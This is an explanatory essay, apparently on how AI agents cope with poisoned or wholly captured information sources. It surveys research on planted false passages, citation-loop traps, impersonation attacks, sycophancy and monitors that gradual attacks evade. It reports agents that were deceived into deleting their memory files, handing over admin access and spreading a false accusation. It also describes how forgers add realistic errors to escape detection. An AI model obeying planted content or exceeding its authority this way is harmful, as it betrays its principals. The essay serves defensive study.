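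Capacity limits could be an innocent cause, since a country that can process only 500 tests a day may report 500 cases every day. Kobak thinks this is unlikely here, because most of the anomalies were in deaths and many appeared in weeks when the numbers were below earlier peaks. Officials might also have spread a backlog evenly over several days without wanting to deceive anyone.

Separate records gave a better reason for suspicion. Kobak compared official Covid deaths with excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal level. Of the ten countries with the largest gaps between the two, the top eight also had too little variation in their official figures. The smooth figures were a reason to check those countries, and the death registers provided the evidence that the totals were too low. Normal variation would not have shown that a country's figures were accurate.

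*Authoritarian Governments Appear to Manipulate COVID Data (2020)* explains that investigators look for smooth rather than erratic data because governments gain little by adding variation. Once governments know someone is checking, they have more reason to add it.

Medical researchers have caught fabricated trials in a similar way. According to *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, some fabricators made their groups of patients very alike to avoid worrying reviewers, and the close match later exposed them. Hujoel and Hujoel (2026), in *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials*, report that an unusual variance helped uncover misconduct behind more than 200 retractions.

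These tests can mislead if the measurements are correlated. Two groups with similar average heights will probably have similar average weights, so an investigator who counts these as separate coincidences overstates the evidence. Proschan and Shaw (2020) show in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials* that without information about the correlations, it is extremely difficult to prove that a table is inconsistent with chance.

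One case looks much like the valve fraud. Two apparently independent reports on nutritional supplements for elderly people supported an earlier study. *Nutritional supplements and infection in the elderly* found that they agreed with it more closely than chance would allow. The scores they reported on one measure also varied less than a tenth as much as in comparable studies. The investigators then tried to find one report's author. They found no trace of the clinic given as the author's workplace, and the postal address was a rented mailbox in Canada.

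### Records without gaps or corrections

Honest records usually have gaps. If each patient in a year-long trial has a 5% chance of dropping out, the chance that all 100 patients finish is 0.6%. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* therefore treats a long, demanding study with no missing data as suspicious. A short study with a single measurement may legitimately have no missing data.

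Honest work also normally leaves corrections behind, so having too few can be a warning sign. In *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, an antibiotic study, the organisers looked for clinics with unusually few missing values and unusually few queries about their data. Leo Marks suspected the ungarbled wartime messages for the same reason.

An agent can check whether a supplier's history is suspiciously clean. A firm that has traded since 2014 has probably changed a contact address, corrected a product sheet or received a complaint. Suppose 20% of genuine firms of that age have no complaints in the supplier database, compared with 95% of invented ones. Finding no complaints then has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, which raises the probability that the firm is invented from 1% to 4.6%. A small firm with few customers may have neither complaints nor corrections, so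 the agent shouldn't treat the absence of each as independent evidence.

### Mendel's peas

The best-known dispute about data that fit too well concerns Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, and it is still unsettled. Mendel bred about 29,000 pea plants and published his results in 1866. They later became the foundation of genetics. His theory predicted, for example, three round seeds for every wrinkled one. Among 7,324 seeds he counted 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled, where an exact 3:1 ratio would be 5,493 and 1,831.

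Statisticians measure such a gap with the chi-square statistic, which squares each difference from the expected count, divides it by that count and adds up the results:

$$\chi^2=\frac{19^2}{5493}+\frac{19^2}{1831}\approx 0.26.$$

If the theory is right, chance alone produces an average mismatch score of 1 per comparison. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher added up the scores from all of Mendel's experiments. The total should have been about 84, but it was 41.6. Pires and Branco (2010) report in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* that Fisher put the probability of such a close fit at 7 in 100,000. Their million simulations gave about 2 in 100,000.

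Fisher concluded that someone had falsified most of the data, possibly an assistant who knew what Mendel expected. As a student, Fisher had suggested that Mendel unconsciously counted doubtful plants in favour of the theory. Pires and Branco also favour unconscious bias, and their probability model based on it fits the data without assuming fraud.

Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, find that Mendel's results fit about as closely as chance would produce, so they see nothing to explain. They argue that Mendel may have used the same plants to study two traits, in which case Fisher shouldn't have added the results together as if they were independent. Sussmilch, Ross and Reid (2022), in *Mendel*, add that Mendel reported some poor fits, including a plant with 43 round seeds and 2 wrinkled ones. They also note that researchers have ruled out the explanation that peas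 naturally produce unusually exact ratios, because later breeders' results show normal variation.

Specialists still disagree about whether anyone tidied Mendel's data, despite having the published counts and decades to study them, so an agent with an hour to check a supplier should be modest about what neat records prove. Mendel's laws are correct either way. When records look too good, an agent has reason to stop relying on them, but their neatness doesn't show that the conclusions they support are false.

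### Adding realistic mistakes

All these signs depend on the adversary being careless. If a fraudster controls a hundred sources and makes each depart from the lie at random 10% of the time, they will disagree exactly as often as the honest sources in the earlier example, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The fraudster loses very little by doing this, because about ninety sources still support the lie.

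Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, measured how far such tidying-up can go. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, invent 12 patient datasets and ran 304 checks on them. The checks found 103 signs of fabrication, such as clinic visits at weekends, ages that didn't match birth dates, and almost no correlation between measurements. They then built a version of the model with detailed instructions for avoiding these mistakes. Its 12 datasets had 14 signs of fabrication, and four passed as authentic.

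The other eight still had flaws, partly because realistic errors have to fit together. Suppose the pressures in patients' left and right eyes have a correlation of 0.8. A forger who thinks the figures look too smooth might double their variance by adding separate random noise to each eye. This makes the variation look better but lowers the correlation to 0.4. To get both right, the forger needs to know how the pressures in real eyes vary together, and needs the same knowledge for every other pair of measurements an investigator might compare.

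Invented mistakes also have to fit the other evidence. If the valve fraudster adds a late delivery to make the firm look real, the customer should remember it, the complaint should be dated after the order, and any refund should appear in the accounts. A language model can easily keep these details consistent as long as the fraudster controls all the records. But the haulage company should also have a record of the delivery, and the fraudster can't add one there. So each realistic flaw gives an agent with an independent channel something more to check.

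The fraudster can avoid most of this work by copying a genuine valve maker's records under a new name. The copy includes real late deliveries, gaps and corrections that all fit together, so it will pass any test for excessive neatness. The agent could still ask the haulage company whose deliveries they were.

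## Do today's AI agents notice when their sources lie?

A careful agent would call the haulage company, but few of the AI agents researchers have tested check this thoroughly. Many accept a false source even when true sources in the same search results contradict it. Newer models do better but still fail often. Almost all the experiments leave true information available to the agent, so they measure how agents cope with poisoning and give only indirect evidence about capture.

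*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts attacks on an agent's surroundings into six types. According to The Decoder, these target the agent's perception, reasoning, memory and actions, groups of agents, and the human supervisor. The paper compares an agent to a self-driving car, which has to recognise and reject tampered traffic signs. The classification identifies where an agent can go wrong but doesn't measure how often this happens.

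### False passages among true ones

Zhan and colleagues built a test system called POTEMKIN, which intercepts the results from an agent's tools and alters them before the agent sees them. In one experiment, agents searched for evidence on 150 claims and judged each one true or false. Each search returned ten passages, of which one, three or five were false. The agents ran on five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3.

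With no false passages, 7.9% of the verdicts were wrong. When one of the ten passages was false, 40.2% were wrong, rising to 55.8% with three false passages and 57.9% with five. These percentages exclude runs in which the agent declined to give a verdict. The first false passage raised the error rate more than the next four combined, so the agents can't simply have been following the majority.

Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled agents most, with 54.8% of verdicts wrong. The figure was 42.4% for formal passages full of citations and 36.9% for gossipy ones. For example, one false claim was that a 2020 New Zealand law allows controversial abortion methods. A planted passage stated flatly that the law doesn't prohibit particular procedures, and GPT-4o judged the claim true with high confidence. Zhan and colleagues suspect that models have learned to distrust writing that tries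 hard to persuade. If so, the valve fraudster's plain database entry would probably mislead an agent more than the glowing reviews would.

The researchers also compared claims that differed only in phrases such as "results suggest" and "results prove". Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of the cautious true claims and 6.8% of the confident ones. Cautious wording made little difference to how often they accepted false claims. If this difference is real, it puts honest sources at a disadvantage, because they often admit uncertainty and a fraudster doesn't have to. But it amounts to only about ten errors against five, and the whole increase came from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

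Agents that analyse data have a similar weakness. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), agents running a GPT model completed 92% to 99% of 118 tasks when their tools returned correct results, depending on the software framework around the model. They completed 59% to 67% when the results were corrupted. In a wider comparison of nine combinations of model and framework, all nine did worse on numerical tasks with corrupted tools, and eight did worse on tasks about the meaning or structure of the data. The ninth did slightly better on those tasks.

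### One false result at the top

An agent may recognise a false passage because it remembers the truth from training. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) removed that advantage by generating four invented worlds. These contained 15,476 articles on 77 websites about laws, companies and court cases that don't exist. They asked agents 587 questions about these worlds, after discarding any that GPT-5 could often answer without searching. In the attack condition, they placed one false article above the genuine results of the agent's first search. They let the agents search and read for up to 100 rounds and instructed them to be sceptical and compare sources.

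| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models answered almost nothing correctly in either condition. All six came from OpenAI.

One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million and described $2.5 million as a widespread mistake. Begby calls this tactic evidential preemption. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

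The agents searched barely more when their sources conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with the false article present and 6.45 without it. More searching wouldn't always have helped, though. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 calls trying to put a series of regulatory events in order and still got the order wrong. The models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell sharply, so a principal relying on that confidence would have had no warning.

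People using the same search tool answered 98% of a sample of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it, so the truth was findable. But these results are a weak basis for comparing people with models. The sample had only 50 questions, all from one world. Participants answered each question under both conditions, so anyone who saw the false article the second time had already seen the genuine sources. GPT-5 was also 33 points behind them even without the false article, which suggests that it had trouble combining sources in general.

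Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat a high search rank as a sign of reliability. They didn't test the same article lower in the results, so they can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its content.

### When all the evidence is false

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to capture. Its test, MisBelief, gives a model a false claim and several pieces of evidence, all invented to support it. The model has no search tool, so it can compare the evidence only with what it learned in training. It then rates the claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

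The test uses 4,800 false claims based on real news stories. GPT-5 gave the hardest third an average rating of 1.94 without evidence and 1.72 with first-draft evidence, so it seems to have noticed that something was wrong. The rating rose to 3.91 after another model revised the evidence three times to remove conflicts with well-known facts.

Wan and colleagues report that ratings rose by an average of 93.0% across models and 119.6% for GPT-5. These percentages are misleading because the scale starts at 1. On a scale from 0 to 4, the 102% rise in GPT-5's rating on the hardest claims would be 210%. The change in advice is easier to interpret. After seeing false evidence, GPT-5 changed its answers to 29% of 800 requests for advice, often replacing a cautious recommendation with a riskier one.

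Qwen-Turbo was more credulous when it reasoned step by step, rating the hardest claims 4.05 with reasoning on and 3.36 with it off. Wan and colleagues think reasoning led the model to check whether the evidence was consistent, and it was. An agent that reasons more about a captured environment may likewise become more confident in it.

The models may have been right to revise their conclusions, depending on how likely they should have thought capture was. Suppose a model gives a claim a 20% chance of being true. Honest sources would produce this much supporting evidence 40% of the time if the claim were true and 2% of the time if it were false, while an adversary would produce it either way. The evidence should raise the claim's probability to 77% if the prior probability that the sources are captured is 1%, but to only 26% if that prior is 50%.

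The models had no particular reason to expect an adversary. Human experts also judged 89.5% of the evidence credible. The ratings therefore reflect how convincing the forgeries were as well as how easily the models were fooled.

### Believing the lie or refusing to answer

An agent that finds a contradiction may refuse to answer. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) count these refusals separately from cases where the agent believes the lie. They gave search agents questions that require combining facts from several documents, while an attacker mixed forged material into the genuine search results. They also described the attacker's current methods to some of the agents.

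The study tested five models. The table gives the two newest models' results in the first round of attacks, averaged over three sets of 100 questions. An answer counted as correct only if the agent hadn't relied on the forgery.

| Model and condition | Correct | Relied on the forgery | Refused because of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, no attack | 83% | | |
| GLM-5.1, attacked | 18% | 18% | 61% |
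| GLM-5.1, attacked with a warning | 63% | 4% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.5, no attack | 80% | | |
| Kimi K2.5, attacked | 34% | 16% | 31% |
| Kimi K2.5, attacked with a warning | 40% | 8% | 35% |

GLM-5.1's refusals to answer outnumbered the cases where it relied on the forgery by more than three to one. The attacker adapted for two more rounds, and the researchers updated the warnings to match. With an updated warning, GLM-5.1 did about as well in the third round as in the first. Kimi K2.5 relied on the forgery in only 7% of cases, but it refused to answer in 46% and answered correctly in just 30%.

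The kind of attack matters as much as the model. When Wang and colleagues used an older attack without a warning, GLM-5.1 relied on the forgery 43% of the time and refused 4%. With a warning, it relied on the forgery 6% of the time and answered 81% of questions correctly, almost as many as without an attack.

The agents refused partly because the researchers had told them to do so whenever documents clearly contradicted each other, and had forbidden them to judge which document was more credible or to use their own knowledge. The researchers had also switched off step-by-step reasoning. An agent with more freedom might have resolved some of the conflicts, either correctly or in the forger's favour.

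Refusal is a serious weakness if anyone who can plant a forged page can stop an agent from answering. For a captured agent, though, refusing would often be the best outcome. These agents refused because genuine documents contradicted the forgery, and a captured agent has none, so GLM-5.1's 61% refusal rate doesn't measure how often it would notice capture. In many of those cases, it might have believed the lie if nothing had contradicted it.

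### Traps that don't depend on belief

Zhan and colleagues also tested an attack they call the Maze, which wastes an agent's time without having to convince it of anything. They asked agents to review the research on a topic using records of 9,878 real papers and their citations. They added invented papers that cited one another in a circle. The agents had ten tool calls, so each call used on an invented paper left one fewer for the real ones.

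The valve fraudster could do something similar by having every reference recommend two more people to call. The agent might then run out of time before checking the company register.

GPT-4o entered the trap in 94.6% of runs, Qwen2.5 in 96.1%, DeepSeek-V3 in 74.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Llama 3 entered in only 5.6%, but the low rate doesn't show caution. Llama 3 opened a paper and followed its references in just 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those. When agents entered, more than half the papers they visited were invented. Zhan and colleagues describe the result as "infinite loops", but agents circled repeatedly in only 0.9% of runs. Most of the others circled once and ran out of calls, or cited the invented papers without circling.

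Claude 3.5 Sonnet often escaped the traps because it used its knowledge from before the attack to detect that a famous paper was missing from the tools' results. It then relied on that knowledge instead of the results. GPT-4o was much less discriminating and entered 52.4% of the traps even when the invented papers had obvious flaws.

Resisting false passages is a different skill from avoiding the maze. The first depends on how an agent judges what it reads, and the second on how readily it follows links. A statistical model trained to predict the success of one attack did little better than guessing when tried on the other, scoring 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where 0.5 is guessing. Developers therefore need to test for both.

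Among the four models in Zhan and colleagues' tests that regularly used their tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least affected by both attacks and Qwen2.5 the most. These results don't support the paper's further claim that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other.

They repeated both tests on models from late 2025 and early 2026. The table compares these models with older ones from the same developers. Half the passages in the first test were false.

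| Older and newer model | Wrong verdicts | Entered the maze |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | 58.0% → 39.1% | 94.6% → 51.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% → 26.3% | 25.3% → 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 | 76.2% → 46.5% | 96.1% → 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2 | 66.2% → 52.4% | 74.7% → 71.4% |

All four developers' models got better at resisting false passages, but only OpenAI's clearly improved in the maze. Claude's higher figure may be partly due to greater use of tools, since the older Claude followed references in only a quarter of its runs and entered the trap in about half of those. Each figure for a newer model is based on 84 to 100 runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

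These models already have successors, but at least one of those was still vulnerable. In the *PIPES* experiments, an undefended agent running GPT-5.6 Luna fell for about a fifth of the attacks, though they were a different kind of attack.

### What suspicion costs

The simplest defence is to tell an agent to examine its tool results critically. When Zhan and colleagues did this, the success rate of false passages fell from 41% to 14%, and the maze stopped working. But agents also rejected genuine results, so the share of tasks they completed under honest conditions fell from 83% to 54%.

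Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how common attacks are. For every 100 attacks with false passages, it prevents 27 from succeeding, but it also leaves 29 more of every 100 honest tasks unfinished. If being misled is ten times as bad as leaving a task unfinished, the instruction is worth using only when more than about one task in ten is under attack. If one task in a hundred is under attack, being misled has to be more than a hundred times as bad.

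Zhan and colleagues also tried a filter that removes text a language model scores as unusual. It reduced the success rate of false passages from 41% to 22%, but also reduced the completion rate of honest tasks from 83% to 48%. The same kind of filter made almost no difference in Wang and colleagues' tests, because the forged documents read like ordinary prose. Describing the attacker's methods to the agent worked much better, but a defender must first learn what those methods are.

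Wan and colleagues propose having a second model describe the intention behind each piece of evidence before the main model sees it, such as using selective quotation to make a weak claim look established. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, GPT-5's rating of the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. With GPT-5 as the second model, it fell only to 3.37. GPT-4.1 had written the false evidence, which may have helped it recognise the intention. Across all the combinations tested, the average reduction ranged from 8.4% to 40.9%.

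These results don't show whether the method can tell false evidence from true, because all 4,800 claims were false. GPT-5 correctly classified about 99% of the false evidence as meant to support its claim, but honest evidence usually is too. For example, a genuine test certificate is meant to convince buyers that a valve is safe. If the second model gives equally strong warnings about true and false evidence, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the main model should ignore it. The researchers would need to repeat the test with true claims and honest evidence, and measure how far those ratings fell.

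### Watching a group of agents for change

If individual agents miss a lie, someone watching many of them might still notice its effects. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts a method that factories use to spot production faults. A monitor regularly asks every agent the same questions and combines their answers into one number describing the group's state. The monitor raises an alarm when that number moves outside a band around its usual value.

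In the main simulation, five agents running GPT-4o mini shared answers to 50 questions. Ten of the questions had correct answers that changed from time to time, as with a question about the weather. A monitor with a fixed band kept raising false alarms as the agents learned new answers, but one that based its band on the previous 200 readings mostly avoided this.

Starting at step 400, one agent replaced its answers with a set phrase, eventually doing so 75% of the time. The moving band detected the attack when the agent reached that rate within 10 steps, but mostly missed it when the agent took 800 steps, because the band shifted along with the readings. The honest agents' accuracy partly recovered after the fast attack but settled at a lower level after the slow one.

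Suppose the readings normally vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor raises the alarm when a reading is three standard deviations from the average of the last 200 readings. If an attacker raises the readings by 0.01 per step, they will be only about 1 above that average, because the average lags by about 100 steps. After 800 steps the readings have moved by 8, which would have set off the alarm at once if it had happened suddenly.

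Helm and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that enough hostile agents can produce any shift below a certain size while keeping the alarm rate close to normal. They suspect, but haven't proved, that no monitor can both allow honest learning and catch every attacker. Hybrid navigation units on aircraft have the same weakness because they keep correcting themselves towards a signal that may be false.

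A monitor could reduce the problem by keeping a fixed band for the 40 questions whose answers never change. Once the agents have learned those answers, they have no reason to change them if the news is honest. The attacker could respond by lying only about the other ten.

The evidence comes only from simulations with a crude attacker. The runs that measured how often alarms occurred, some with up to 100,000 agents, used a simple program in place of the language model. The method also monitors what agents say instead of where they got it, so it can't distinguish a change in a group's answers caused by a lie from one caused by real news. If an adversary captured the group before monitoring began, there may be no change to detect.

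### How close the tests come to capture

In most of these experiments, an agent could have found the truth by reading another passage or running another search. The results therefore suggest an upper limit on how well the same agents would do under capture. If GPT-5 answers 18.2% of questions correctly when thousands of genuine articles are available, it is unlikely to do better when there are none. The limit is rough because an agent might become suspicious of a wholly invented environment for reasons that don't arise when only one article is false.

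MisBelief removes the true evidence and also prevents the agent from investigating. The model can only rate a claim, so it can't call the haulage company or look in the company register. Yu and colleagues' experiment, in which one agent spread claims about invented things, did allow searching. But its simulated web contained nothing that contradicted the claims, so even a diligent agent had nowhere to check them.

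These three tests also fail to credit an agent for recognising that it can't trust its sources. A captured agent often can't work out the right answer, and the most useful thing it can do is say so. Zhan and colleagues leave such responses out of their error rate, Shah and Ozgur count them as wrong answers, and Wang and colleagues count refusals caused by a forgery as successes for the attacker.

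Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent the same task in an honest environment and in a completely false one, without telling it which was which, and counting how often it raised the alarm in each. If it did so in 60% of captured runs and 20% of honest ones, the alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 3, and would raise a 1% prior probability of capture to only about 3%. Both environments should also include one independent channel that takes some effort to use, such as a company register with a slow enquiry service. An agent that always checks the register before a large purchase could avoid the fraud without ever suspecting it.

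## How much should one contrary report from the principal count?

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*, Amazon's founder says that "when the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." His example comes from the company's early years, when its figures showed that callers waited less than 60 seconds for customer service, but customers kept complaining that they waited longer. When the head of customer service defended the figure in a meeting, Bezos dialled the number there and waited for what he recalls as more than ten minutes.

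Accounts of the anecdote differ. Bhardwaj's *Amazon executives sat through a brutally uncomfortable phone call* retells it from Brad Stone's book about Amazon, which relied on several people who were at the meeting. They remembered a wait of about four and a half minutes. In their version, the executive gave the figure without any proof at a daily holiday-season meeting, whereas Bezos remembers a weekly review with the figure in the documents. Both waits are far too long, but the longer one is stronger evidence. If waits averaged one minute and were exponentially distributed, like the gaps between Bitcoin blocks, about one call in 90 would take four and a half minutes or more, and one in 22,000 would take ten or more.

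Bezos treats a disagreement between anecdotes and data as a reason to examine the data, not as a reason to believe every anecdote. He says the usual fault is that the company measured the wrong thing. Nobody was deceiving Amazon, but a captured agent is in a worse position because a remark from its principal may be the only input the adversary didn't write.

### The most that agreeing data can prove

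Let $H$ be the claim that the valve supplier is sound, and let $D$ be a large body of data that all supports it. Let $c$ be the capture prior, and assume for now that capture is equally likely whether the supplier is sound or not. The data favour the claim by the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

The top of this fraction can't exceed 1. The bottom can't be less than $c$, because an unsound supplier has captured the agent with probability $c$, and the data then support the claim anyway. The ratio therefore can't exceed $1/c$, however much data the agent collects. The hidden memory fault in the prime-number test sets the same kind of limit.

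If the agent starts from even odds and $c$ is 1%, the best possible data give odds of 100 to 1 that the supplier is sound. The manufacturer's production manager then tells the agent that a former colleague paid this supplier and received nothing. If principals make such a report for 20% of unsound suppliers and 1% of sound ones, its likelihood ratio is 20, and the odds fall to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. If $c$ is 0.1%, the data give odds of 1,000 to 1, and the report lowers them to 50 to 1, or 98%.

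Weaker data fall short of the cap. If the data would have a likelihood ratio of $L$ in an honest environment, and a sound supplier would always produce them, their actual ratio is

$$\frac{1}{(1-c)/L+c}.$$

| Ratio if capture were impossible | Actual ratio, $c$ = 1% | Probability after the report | Actual ratio, $c$ = 0.1% | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 31% | 9.9 | 33% |
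| 100 | 50 | 72% | 91 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 82% | 500 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 83% | 999 | 98% |

With a capture prior of 1%, making the data a thousand times stronger raises the final probability only from 82% to 83%. An agent therefore gains almost nothing by responding to the manager's report with a search for more of the same data.

The report also raises the probability of capture, from about 2% to 17.5% with the strongest data and a $c$ of 1%. Such data would almost never be wrong in an environment that had not been captured, so if the manager is right, the agent's environment almost certainly has been.

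The assumption about $c$ matters too, because a fraudster has little reason to forge evidence about a sound supplier. The probability of capture when the claim is false limits how strongly the data can support the claim. Suppose 1% of all checks happen under capture, half of all suppliers are unsound, and every capture hides an unsound one. Then 2% of checks on unsound suppliers are captured, the cap is 50 instead of 100, and the manager's report leaves odds of 2.5 to 1, or 71%. An agent that used the overall rate of 1% would be too confident.

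### Failures the principal was bound to see

There is a good case for ignoring anecdotes. Suppose the manager has handled 500 deliveries from many suppliers, of which 1% go wrong. The chance of having seen at least one failure is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%.$$

If 5% of deliveries went wrong, the manager would be practically certain to have seen a failure. A manager who passes on any failure would therefore have one to report in either case, so the report gives the agent almost no evidence about which rate is correct. It counts slightly against a very low rate, because if only one delivery in 1,000 failed, the manager would have had a 39% chance of seeing a failure.

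The result changes if the manager picks one delivery at random and finds that it failed, because that is five times as likely at a 5% failure rate as at a 1% rate. Bezos's telephone call was good evidence for the same reason. A company that answers enough calls will receive complaints about waiting even if its average wait is short, but Bezos chose his call before knowing how long he would wait.

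Selection also affects the maxim, because people retell the meeting where the complaints turned out to be right, but nobody records how often the figures were right instead. Bezos may be correct that anecdotes usually win, but he doesn't give a count of the cases.

Before giving weight to a report, an agent should check whether it is consistent with the data the agent already has. If the supplier database shows that 98% of the firm's deliveries arrived on time, a late delivery is one of the expected 2% and doesn't contradict the data. If the firm claims on its website that it has never missed a deadline, one late delivery refutes the claim, so the agent only needs to check whether the delivery really was late. Even if it was, the false claim doesn't prove that the supplier is a fraud, since honest firms also exaggerate.

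A single report can also be evidence that a source drops records. Suppose the manager filed a complaint in the supplier database last month, but the database shows no complaints. If nobody has tampered with the database, a backlog might keep the complaint from appearing 5% of the time, whereas a fraudster's database would never show it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 20, which raises the probability that a fraudster controls the database from 1% to about 17%. The number of other deliveries the manager has seen doesn't matter, because the report concerns one specific record that should be there.

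### One witness against thousands

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since David Hume published his essay on miracles in 1748. Hume held that uniform experience of ordinary events usually outweighs testimony that something extraordinary happened. John Earman replied in 2000 that uniform experience never makes the extraordinary impossible. If an urn has yielded $n$ black balls and no white ones, the chance that the next is white is $1/(n+2)$ by a standard calculation. That chance shrinks as $n$ grows but never reaches zero.

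Earman also pointed out that a witness's general error rate is the wrong figure to use. Suppose a witness who is wrong 10% of the time names John Doe as the winner of a lottery with a million tickets. If John Doe won, the witness names him 90% of the time. If he lost, the witness names him only by making a mistake and picking his name out of 999,999 wrong ones. This is unlikely enough to offset the million-to-one odds against John Doe, so the probability that he won is 90%. The manager's report is likewise stronger evidence because it names this particular supplier, unless the manager had some other reason to name it, such as a grudge.

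Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, adds that people mostly know about ordinary events from testimony as well. Imagine that $n$ witnesses each draw a ball and report black, and one more reports white. Let $v$ be the unknown chance of drawing white and $d$ the unknown chance that a witness reports the wrong colour. The probability that all $n$ witnesses report black is

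$$(1-v-d+2vd)^n.$$

If $n$ is large, this is tiny unless $v$ and $d$ are both close to zero. So the white report is either a correct report of a very rare draw (probability about $v$) or a very rare mistake (probability about $d$). The long run of black reports lowers $v$ and $d$ equally, so the probability that the ball was white approaches 50%.

Known mistakes lower the figure. Palonen gets roughly 20% when three earlier white reports turned out to be false. For very large $n$, the equations give $1/(l+2)$ after $l$ false reports, which is 33% after one and 8% after ten. Palonen considers the effect of a few false reports small, but a fall from 50% to 20% would change many decisions.

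The 50% figure depends on strong assumptions. Palonen starts by giving every value of $v$ from 0 to 1 equal weight, and this choice still affects the result however large $n$ gets. If the starting weight is instead proportional to $v^{-0.9}$, which favours very rare events, the limit is 9%. The starting assumption that witnesses are at least 80% reliable, however, matters less as $n$ grows.

The model also gives all witnesses the same error rate, whatever they report. Palonen suspects it would be unjustified to assume that reports of uncommon events are less reliable, and cites the discovery of quasicrystals, which deserved a more open-minded reception. But Palonen chose this example after the discovery had turned out to be real, so it doesn't show how many strange results were mistakes.

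An agent shouldn't adopt 50% as a default. Its database and its manager are different kinds of source, so the accuracy of one is little evidence of the accuracy of the other. More importantly, a thousand agreeing reports are evidence of reliable witnesses only if the witnesses observed separately. If one fraudster wrote them all, they are no evidence of how often honest people make mistakes. Still, in the model, a long run of agreement among honest, independent witnesses is a reason to take the next such witness seriously, even if that witness disagrees.

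### The principal's weaknesses

As with the data, the report's likelihood ratio has a cap. It can't exceed $1/s$, where $s$ is the probability that a sound supplier would still attract such a report. Honest mistakes raise $s$, and so do false reports from anyone who wants the agent to reject good data. The manager's report had a ratio of 20 because only 1% of sound suppliers attracted one. If rival firms planted false complaints about another 4% of sound suppliers, the ratio would be 4 instead. The odds that the supplier is sound would then be 25 to 1 after the report, or a 96% chance.

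The adversary who controls the agent's information may also have deceived the principal. For example, if a fraudster persuades a manager that the company register is out of date, the manager may honestly tell the agent to ignore it. The agent then loses its independent source because it trusts the manager. It should therefore ask how the principal knows. A principal who opened the crate and found it empty has evidence from outside the adversary's control, but one who read the same website as the agent adds nothing new.

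The message may not come from the principal. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents email, file access and accounts on the chat service Discord, and twenty researchers tried to break them. One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner, Chris. In a channel where the agent had already dealt with the researcher, it noticed that the underlying user ID hadn't changed and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and handed over administrative access. In a later test, another researcher used the same trick to send a false emergency report containing an accusation, which the agent emailed to its contacts.

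An agent could catch this trick on Discord by storing the owner's permanent user ID in its instructions. Other services may have no equivalent. The study documents single cases and doesn't estimate how often agents fail. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the team had ignored the agent software's security advice against exposing it to several users.

Another case in *Agents of Chaos* closely resembles capture. A researcher emailed two agents from an unfamiliar address, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents suspected a trick. To check, they asked the Discord account and took its answer, "I am still me, your creator," as proof.

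The agents reached the right conclusion, but their test was worthless. Both the real Andy and a thief using his account would have said yes, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. The agents then cited each other's agreement, though both relied on the same account. They also refused every other form of identification the sender offered because the sender controlled it. That was reasonable, but a real owner who had lost both accounts would have sent much the same email and could not have convinced them. The agents needed a way to identify Andy that they had set up with him beforehand.

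### How AI models respond to users

An agent may also give a genuine principal too much weight. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model goes along with what a user seems to believe against its better judgment. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models multiple-choice questions, each with a statement supporting an answer the model would otherwise have rejected. In the comparison below, half of these answers were correct and half were wrong.

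| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the answer of a source described as trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 was far less sycophantic than the other model by the usual measure, but it was also far less willing to accept a trustworthy source, even when the source was right. Neither model is clearly better at telling good evidence from bad. An agent built on Opus 5 might ignore the one report that could reveal the capture.

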